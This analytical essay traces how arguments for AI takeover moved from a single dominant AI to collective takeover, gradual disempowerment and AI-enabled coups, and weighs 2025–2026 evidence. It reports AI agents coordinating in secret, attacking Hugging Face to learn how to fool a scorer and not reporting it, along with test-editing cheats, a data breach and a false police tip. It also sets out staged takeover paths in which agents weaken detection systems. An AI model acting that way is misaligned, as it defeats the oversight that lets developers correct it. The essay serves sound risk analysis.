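A premise about AI capability can be so strong that the conclusion nearly follows from it alone. Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, humanity will be disempowered. If "capable" means able to succeed against everyone who would resist, this step is hard to dispute. The remaining disagreement is about whether any AI will be that capable and whether it will try.

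Subtracting the 0.05 is also a slight simplification. If people learned that no AI could become dominant, they would have to reassign its 0.1 probability to other futures. If all of it went to futures with powerful AI but no dominant system, the remaining risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If all of it went to futures without powerful AI, the remaining risk would be 0.04. On these numbers, ruling out a dominant AI removes between a little under half and a little over half of the total risk.

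## Who changed their argument, who did not, and why?

Some researchers who came to doubt that a single AI would dominate also lowered their estimate of the risk. But many of the people who now warn of collective takeover or gradual disempowerment had never published an argument that depended on a single AI dominating, so their arguments alone aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### Does a new argument count against an old one?

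In 2020, the researcher Matthew Barnett asked in an online discussion of an essay on the epistemology of AI risk why researchers would shift their arguments if the old ones were sound. He would have expected them to refine the old arguments, but many of the new ones seemed to him too different to be refinements.

Another participant answered with the example of an imaginary researcher, Alice, who writes about a problem that Bostrom did not discuss in 2014. The participant's point was that her choice of topic is hardly evidence that Bostrom was wrong. Barnett replied that even if different people made the new arguments, they would have used the old ones had they found them convincing.

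The two also disagreed about what counts as a refinement. Alice's topic was *inner alignment*, the problem that training may give an AI goals other than the ones its developers rewarded. Barnett thought this only split the old problem of giving AI the right goals into two parts. The other participant thought it was a separate problem, because either part can fail without the other. Barnett had a better example in the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where society gradually goes wrong by pursuing what is easy to measure, because that is hard to describe as a more detailed version of one AI taking over the world.

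The other participant then asked why a single winner mattered, since an AI could have bad goals and reasons to seek power even in a world with many AIs. Barnett answered that a single winner leaves people no second chance. Bostrom had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. Barnett suggested that if AI improved gradually, the children would instead get bigger and bigger firecrackers and learn from the early ones.

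A shift to new arguments is weaker evidence against the old ones if it was likely to happen anyway. Barnett's inference is therefore weak when new people bring the new arguments and much stronger when former believers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old arguments have a 50% chance of being sound. The probability that new researchers publish different arguments might be 60% if the old ones are sound, since few people build a reputation by repeating a famous book, and 90% if they are not. Seeing new arguments should then lower the chance that the old ones are sound only to 40%. Now suppose a well-known defender has a 5% chance of abandoning the old arguments if they are sound and a 40% chance if they are not. Seeing that defender abandon them should lower the chance that they are sound from 50% to 11%.

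Barnett had given up the traditional argument, but he still expected people to lose much of what they care about. He expected changing values and competitive pressures to destroy more of it than technical errors in AI would.

The essay under discussion gave another reason for caution, which is that people who find the first arguments unconvincing usually stop reading. Suppose 1,000 people hear three arguments, and each argument persuades half of those still listening. Only 125 will accept all three. A poll of just these 125 would find complete agreement, even if all three arguments were bad. The same selection can hide changes of mind, because researchers who stop believing in the danger may leave the field.

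### Six arguments for one conclusion

At a conference in 2019, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed how much people's reasons for worrying about AI differed. In Ngo (2019), *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he listed six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

- A superintelligent AI that pursues almost any goal as hard as it can will rapidly take control, before people can correct it.
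- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted from a superintelligent AI, they would not know how to make it pursue that.
- AI systems built with roughly current methods will come to dominate the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them.
- No human would stay safe with absolute power over a very long time, so an AI that faithfully extends one person's values could still produce a terrible future.
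- People might misuse AI, or hackers might turn it against its owners.
- AI will have such large effects that trying to steer them is worthwhile, whatever form they take.

Ngo attributed the argument about rapid control to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and thought most of the other arguments came from it or built on it. He considered the growing number of arguments weak evidence against their quality. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe.

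He also offered a reply, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried about deliberate use, accidental use, a much larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. Members of an anti-nuclear movement might have disagreed about which of these was the real danger and still been right to worry. The runaway reaction turned out to be impossible, but deliberate use was still just as dangerous. The comparison shows that people can have varied reasons for worrying about a real danger, but not that varied reasons are good ones, since nuclear weapons were dangerous because at least one of the four worries was correct by itself.

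Ngo's suspicion also applies less well where the conclusion has changed. A writer who once predicted extinction and now predicts that people will be rich but powerless is defending a different claim. Both outcomes can count as an existential catastrophe, so using the same term for both may make the conclusion look more constant than it is.

### A believer who changed his mind

Ben Garfinkel is the clearest example of someone who believed the classic argument and then lost confidence in it. He became interested in AI risk after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he estimated that the probability he assigned to an existential accident with AI had fallen roughly tenfold.

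Garfinkel objected mainly to what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has only modest effects until, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears with roughly the full range of human abilities. He thought it more natural to expect AI to take over a few more tasks each year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, many others would already have transformed the economy, and people would have seen smaller versions of most safety problems. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, but did not consider the figure robust.

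Garfinkel knew of a possible counterexample in human evolution. Chimpanzees make only very simple tools and humans have travelled to the Moon, although relatively few generations separate the two species from their common ancestor. AI might similarly achieve little for a long time and then a great deal at once. Garfinkel said that a careful comparison between evolution and AI development could change his mind, but he knew of no published argument that made the comparison at length.

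He also doubted that developers would first make AI very capable and only then have to find the right goals for it. For example, a simulated cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so developers have to give it better goals before it becomes a useful product. This is a good reply to the idea of a superintelligence with an obviously silly goal, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well to gain people's trust, as Christiano's influence-seekers do.

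Garfinkel criticised a third argument, that AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to do so. He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, but engineers don't choose combinations at random. Similarly, to predict an AI's goals, we need to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

Garfinkel was still concerned about AI risk. He compared himself to a reader who finds a gap in a mathematical proof, which is not a reason to think the theorem is false. His remaining concern came from a much more general argument, that AI systems already have safety problems and these may grow more dangerous as the systems become more powerful. He had also become more worried about other ways AI could affect the long-term future, but not by enough to offset the fall in his original concern.

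Garfinkel was not much more satisfied with the newer arguments, which were mostly found in a few recent blog posts. Robin Hanson had read *What failure looks like* as a claim about principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates work to a person who has different interests and whom they can't fully monitor, such as a mechanic who recommends an unnecessary repair. Hanson objected that economists had not found these problems to be worse when agents are smarter. Christiano replied, but the exchange went little further. Garfinkel thought a claim this important deserved much more discussion than two short posts.

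Hanson's objection works best where the rest of society can still restrain the agent. A brilliant mechanic, for example, has to compete with other garages and can lose a lawsuit. In Christiano's scenario, AI also does the work of the competitors, the inspectors and eventually the police, so the record of human agents may be a poor guide to AI agents. But someone would have to argue for this difference in detail, and Garfinkel's complaint was that such detailed argument was missing.

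### What researchers said when asked

The best evidence of how common such changes were comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of these causes: a single dominant AI, the first half of *What failure looks like*, the second half, a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

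The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. So by 2020 the typical respondent no longer considered a dominant AI much more likely than the alternatives, even though writers had examined that scenario far more thoroughly. Individual views varied a lot. The middle half of the estimates for a dominant AI ranged from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

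Among respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the dominant-AI scenario since their first year in the field. This supports Barnett more than anything in the original exchange did, because it shows that many individuals changed their views, so newcomers did not cause the whole shift.

However, the survey doesn't show that they had rejected the old argument. Suppose a researcher once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, all of it from a dominant AI, and later identified a separate route that added another 10%. The dominant AI's share of the risk would fall from 100% to 50%, although that scenario would be as likely as before. Clarke and colleagues similarly suggested that respondents might simply have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. The survey also relied on respondents' memories of their earlier views and did not include people who had left the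 field.

People in the field disagreed about how far opinion had moved. In a forum discussion with Garfinkel, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one participant was confident that belief in discontinuous progress had declined over the previous three years. Another had not noticed a consistent change among the people they knew. This second participant suggested that some researchers had raised new concerns, while others, such as Christiano, might only have begun to explain publicly what they had long believed.

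Later surveys asked different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. One version asked specifically about people's inability to control AI, but none asked whether one AI or many would be responsible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception is that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society. This is close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but it is one person's answer.

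Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts estimated that, if organisations took no additional precautions, the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 18% from the concentration of power. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The dangerous capabilities category also included both human misuse and misaligned AI, so we cannot infer from the figures which takeover scenario the experts found most plausible.

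A survey before a February 2026 summit on existential risk came closer to the question, but it asked where more effort should go, not what was likely. Of 59 attendees, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Someone could give both answers and still consider misaligned AI the greater danger if they thought it already had enough attention. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and had recommended reading that promoted prioritising the risk of people seizing power.

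### New people, new routes

Some writers have replaced the premise of a single dominant AI, some have added another route to catastrophe alongside it, and some have kept it.

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both replace the premise of a single dominant AI with the possibility that AI systems could overpower people together, but neither did so simply to save a conclusion. In 2012, Karnofsky was a prominent critic of the case for AI risk that Yudkowsky's institute was making. He had come to regard the risk as serious by 2016, years before he published his argument about hundreds of millions of AI copies. Carlsmith's 2021 report set out its own premises from the start and gave a probability for each, so readers can see what the conclusion depends on.

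Christiano's 2019 scenarios added another way humans could lose control. They did not reverse his earlier view, since he had already doubted in 2014 that a small group could gain the advantage Bostrom described. He also kept Bostrom's scenario in case takeoff turned out to be very fast. Kulveit and colleagues likewise present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to two scenarios that had motivated most earlier work, deliberate misuse and a misaligned AI that acts abruptly to secure a decisive strategic advantage, but their argument does not rule out such an AI.

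*Why do we need social singularity?* groups the literature in a way that supports this picture. It cites works by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Carlsmith, Karnofsky and others for sudden takeover, and works by Krook, Ishizaki and Sugiyama, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues for gradual scenarios. No lead author it names appears in both groups. But it groups works by speed, so it puts Carlsmith and Karnofsky with Bostrom even though their arguments do not need a single dominant AI.

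Sotala comes closest to changing his own argument. He relied on a decisive advantage in 2016 and no longer required one in 2018, though he kept it as one possibility among several. Adding routes in this way should not make anyone less worried. Garfinkel's estimate, by contrast, fell because he lost confidence in the main route and found no replacement he considered equally strong.

### Who still expects one AI to win

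Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept the premise of a single dominant AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They illustrate this with a story in which one AI, Sable, escapes from the company that made it, spreads copies of itself and works through people who do not know what they are serving. They don't claim to know that events would follow this path. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose without predicting the moves.

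Yudkowsky has revised his account of how AI would come to have bad goals, but he still expects a single AI to win. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, he was warning of extinction as early as 2001 and thought an AI might improve itself to superintelligence within days or hours. He was at first sceptical of deep learning and thought explicit programming was a more feasible route to advanced AI. The 2025 book instead emphasises that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces.

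In a 2022 essay, he also answered people who expect several superintelligences, arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably coordinate well enough to behave as one agent. If so, it hardly matters to humanity whether one AI wins or ten do. His conclusion then depends less on there being a single winner, but it relies on AIs being able to trust one another, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave reasons to doubt.

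Bostrom's main publications since 2024 have been about questions other than AI takeover. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give people's lives meaning if AI solved most practical problems. In a 2025 working paper, he proposed that companies developing advanced AI should open their ownership to investors around the world. Wide ownership could make a dominant company less dangerous to everyone else, but a company could still become dominant. He neither withdraws the takeover argument in these works nor defends it against its critics, so they give little evidence of how likely he now thinks a takeover is.

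### The same advantage in different hands

Some recent writers still base their arguments on AI having a very large advantage, but no longer assume that a single AI holds it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a leading American company and a Chinese rival both develop superintelligent AI. In one of its two endings, both AIs are misaligned, and the American one is ahead but still has reason to bargain. They negotiate a deal that looks to their governments like a peace treaty, and build a joint successor that serves a compromise between their goals. The successor later kills nearly everyone.

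Neither AI has a decisive strategic advantage over the other when they make the deal. The successor becomes a singleton by agreement, which Bostrom's 2005 definition allowed. The scenario is consistent with Kokotajlo's correction of his 2019 argument about slow takeoffs, because the leader does not have to finish before its rival starts. Instead, it assumes that two misaligned AIs can make an agreement and keep it long enough to remove the people in their way.

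In other work, a government holds the decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States and China would race to build AI that could match people at most tasks. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* finds that the idea of a decisive advantage underlies much AI policy, often without being named. It also proposes a narrower definition, under which an actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and must plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that killed 99% of humanity could then give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would not plausibly use it. The definition combines having an advantage with being prepared to use it, which Bostrom treated separately.

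Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) goes further by giving the advantage to a few people, or even one. Soldiers and officials may refuse to take part in a coup, but a ruler could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him or her. The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later help to seize power. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning or hacking. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

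Such a coup would take less power than the takeover Bostrom describes, since the plotters only have to overcome opposition within one country. They may also start with legal control of its army or its most advanced AI. If the country were far enough ahead of the rest, they could then extend their rule abroad, but the coup would be a disaster for the country's own people even if they never did.

AI could help people stage a coup even if it were not misaligned. In Bostrom's argument, an AI that reliably did what its controller wanted would remove the main danger, but such an AI is what coup plotters need, and one that sometimes refused orders might stop them. Someone who worries about both misaligned AI and coups therefore cannot just ask developers to make AI more obedient, because it also matters whose orders it follows and which orders it refuses.

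## Does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 favour one of the versions?

By late 2026, several American companies had AI systems of similar ability, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and more than a thousand AI agents had organised themselves, without permission, to cheat on a test. These facts are modest evidence against the idea that one project already has a commanding lead, and weaker evidence against one gaining such a lead in the next few years. Almost no published figures measure whether humanity as a whole is losing influence.

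### What each version leads us to expect

An observation favours one version over another only if that version made it more likely. Every version expects AI to improve and companies to use more of it, so a record score on a test does not help us choose. The observations in this table could:

| Version | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Single dominant AI | One project's lead grows, and its discoveries stay private | Rivals catch up within months even as AI speeds up research |
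| Collective takeover | Several developers have similarly capable systems that share faults and cooperate without permission | Agents compete with one another or report one another to people |
| Gradual disempowerment | Decisions pass to AI while people's income and influence fall | People delegate tasks but keep their income and can still overrule the AI |

The evidence on delegation is also relevant to the scenario in which people deliberately hand control to AI. Accumulative risk is harder to assess with such evidence because it depends on how fast society repairs damage.

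Close competition in 2026 is only limited evidence against a single winner, since Bostrom thought the decisive gap might open within days or months once a takeoff had begun. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that one AI will eventually dominate, and that close competition at this stage is 60% likely if one will and 80% likely if none will. Seeing close competition would then lower the 20% only to about 16%. Any version that puts the important events later will be similarly hard to test now.

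### Who is ahead, and by how much?

The strongest public models in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable scored 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra's score therefore rose by about 30 points with the adapted setup, more than three times the gap between the two models on the standard one. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

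We would expect this if innovations spread quickly, and it favours the versions with many AI systems, but only moderately. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so one of them could have a large lead that outsiders cannot see.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, has had some access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A danger found across the industry fits a collective takeover better than a takeover by a single dominant AI, but the conclusion does not imply that different companies' systems would help one another.

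The gap between countries is much larger in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects the Huawei data centre to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

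Epoch AI also compared Nvidia with Huawei. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and gets nearly 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. For 2028, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about 100 times the total output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but still only a ninth of the output.

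A gap this large could help the United States gain a decisive advantage over China, as Aschenbrenner expected. It is weaker evidence for a single dominant AI, since several rival American companies can buy Nvidia's chips. It has not produced a similar gap in what the models can do. Chinese developers can use foreign chips as well as Huawei's, and they can learn from published research and from other companies' models. Hanson's claim that innovations spread therefore fits this evidence better than a forecast based on chips alone.

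### Could AI-led research reopen a large lead?

A company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull away from competitors that are close to it now. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this. According to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the headline result was that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

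IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. "Leading" meant that the AI could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

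The rise is striking even if a Claude model is an imperfect judge of Claude. But AI leading a quarter of the work may not make research much faster. If the 26% took no time, the rest took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does.

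OpenAI measured how often its agents finished research tasks without help, and published the results in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

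Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needs both, the weaker skill can hold it back. OpenAI had already cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

The work is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to almost $6 million per researcher over 250 working days. Costs like these could leave universities and small firms behind well before they open a gap among the richest companies.

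Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. However, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company may have changed in the meantime, or he may have been using a looser standard.

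### What a doubled pace would do to the lead

The most thorough outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI.

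The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimate also relied heavily on tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

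Even if the estimate is right, its effect on the lead depends on the competitors. Suppose one company is three months ahead of a rival and then works at twice the old pace for a year:

| Rival's pace during that year | Lead afterwards, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival would need to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 15 | 15 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 9 | 6 months |
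| Twice as fast | 3 | 1.5 months |

If both companies speed up together, the lead measured in time shrinks, as Kokotajlo realised when he corrected his argument about slow takeoffs. Google DeepMind's October report suggests a case near the first row, while OpenAI's results suggest one closer to the last. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore raises the chance of a single winner, but only a little until we know more about its rivals. Doubling the pace of research also falls far short of the several-hundredfold gain that a company would need on the updated version of Christiano's estimate.

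For one project to dominate, the leader must also keep its discoveries private, and the redactions are evidence about whether this is happening. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about what the information could do, it is keeping some valuable progress private. But we can't tell how much of its total progress that is.

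### The forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate led some forecasters to expect a much faster takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

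All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their methods give median dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028 for AI that can replace the best researchers. The earliest date comes from a model that allows for AI speeding up research further, whereas several of the later ones only extend recent trends.

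METR was the biggest single source for these forecasts, so they are not independent support for its finding. The forecasters' record also suggests some caution, because their estimates have moved enough within a year that they could move back. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They now estimate that the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

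Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much to its research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

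A fast takeoff would make a large lead more likely but would not guarantee one. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff is fast, yet two rival AIs still have reason to bargain. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model's weights. Such a theft could quickly erase a lead that took a year to build.

The forecasts fit gradual disempowerment less well. If AI surpasses experts at nearly everything by 2028, people will have little time to lose their influence on culture and government gradually before AI is also able to seize power. Companies might still hand over decisions very quickly, as in Critch's fastest story. But the slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen only if AI developed more slowly than forecast, or if capable AI did not try to take control for a long time.

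### A thousand agents that found one another

The clearest evidence of joint action comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents cooperated without permission. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult hacking test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent assigned jobs to the others. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

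Ajeya Cotra, another of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. In fact, the agents had worked out a way to get the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, though they gained nothing themselves.

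The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with a 0.25% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of no report would have been about 5%. So either each agent was very unlikely to report the plan, or the agents did not decide independently. The second is probably true, because the agents were similar models that had read the same messages.

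This is strong evidence for one premise of a collective takeover, that AI agents can organise on a large scale against their developer's wishes. It is much weaker evidence for the other premises. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to rule anyone. They also came from a single company, so the incident shows little about whether AIs from different companies, such as Claude and GPT, would work together against their owners. In the crude model of power, copies that plan together count as one large AI, so the incident could equally be an early example of how a single dominant AI might operate.

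In Cotra's account of how such an incident could lead to takeover, agents first form a hidden group inside one company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They then bring newer models into the group and gain control of the company's research as people delegate more of it. By that time, governments and armies may depend on the company's AI. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to start such a group within six months. Judging by how far behaviour had changed, she put the July incident "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months before to a full takeover. The later steps, however, need much more capable agents with much longer-lasting aims.

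Earlier cases of cheating had usually involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Other incidents disclosed in 2026 also looked isolated. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Misbehaviour by one agent shows that developers do not fully control their systems, which would be true under every version involving misaligned AI.

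People responded to the July incident. By the end of August, OpenAI had slowed its frontier development to improve its safeguards, and more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. This is some evidence against the premise that people would ignore warnings until it was too late. Cotra was not sure there would be another warning this clear. The agents had mostly tried to deceive the scorer and had put little effort into hiding from people, but future groups of agents could be more careful.

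The evidence also has gaps. The outside team examined only part of the episode and relied on AI agents to read the enormous record. Those agents sometimes missed things or stated mistakes with confidence.

### Are people losing influence, or just delegating work?

AI companies have already given much of the monitoring of AI to other AI. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. Another system reviews completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. Machines select the 50 most urgent, or about one in 2,000, for a person to see.

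This delegation fits every version in which people lose control to AI. It might let a misaligned system hide inside one company, or let monitors side with the agents they monitor, and it is the kind that Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to encourage. Anthropic can still change its monitors or stop its agents, so this is not yet a loss of control. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

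Some evidence also comes from ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might disempower users by distorting their beliefs about the world, replacing their moral judgement, or leading them to act against their own values. In some conversations, for example, people repeatedly asked for the exact words of messages to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not really been theirs.

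The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health. Even a low rate could affect many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 affected conversations a week.

The study also found moderate or severe risks more often in late 2025 than in late 2024. This trend came from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users rated the risky conversations above average, which may be the most worrying result. A company that trained its AI to win immediate approval could encourage conversations that users later regret, much as Christiano feared would happen with goals that are easy to measure.

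These rates are weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. They measure the risk to an individual in a conversation, not humanity's share of power. A lawyer could understand the world perfectly and act on her own values, yet lose her job and her political influence because a machine had become cheaper. A person could also follow terrible advice from an AI without anyone else losing control of anything. The study shows one way people might stop directing their own choices, but it provides little evidence on whether economies or governments depend on them less.

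Workplaces offer a more direct test. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied AI projects at more than 20 companies in four groups of industries and reported its findings in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), the group found that workers in these projects spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. It found no consistent change in the skills they needed.

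This slightly favours gradual disempowerment over a world in which AI remains a simple tool, but it does little to distinguish gradual disempowerment from the takeover scenarios, which also involve widespread use of AI. Supervisors may even gain bargaining power if a company cannot run its machines without them, but they would lose it if their approval became a formality. The same article describes a warning by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may leave them without the skills to supervise it.

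Labour's share of national income would be a better measure because it also accounts for people whom companies no longer employ. But even a sharp fall could have causes other than automation, such as stronger monopolies or weaker unions. The American labour share had already dropped by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before companies used AI systems like today's. And if the money went to human shareholders, the fall would support Davidson's prediction that a few people will hold most of the economic power more strongly than the claim that humanity is losing that power.

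Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major company decisions, culture, and lawmaking. These figures would test their argument much more directly than wages can. For example, if AI drafted most new laws but legislators often rejected or rewrote the drafts, legislators would still be deciding what became law. If they passed nearly all the drafts unchanged for years, and no longer had staff who could write an alternative, that would be much stronger evidence of gradual disempowerment.

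## Was the old argument revised or replaced?

Whether later writers revised Bostrom's argument or replaced it depends on which claim was essential to it. The most useful candidate is that AI systems together will have more power than people, and that the systems' aims will prevail. By that standard, collective takeover revises the old argument, gradual disempowerment is a borderline case, and accumulative risk and deliberate handover are separate arguments with a similar conclusion. Later writers mostly did not invent their premises to rescue that conclusion, but those premises have led to few confirmed predictions.

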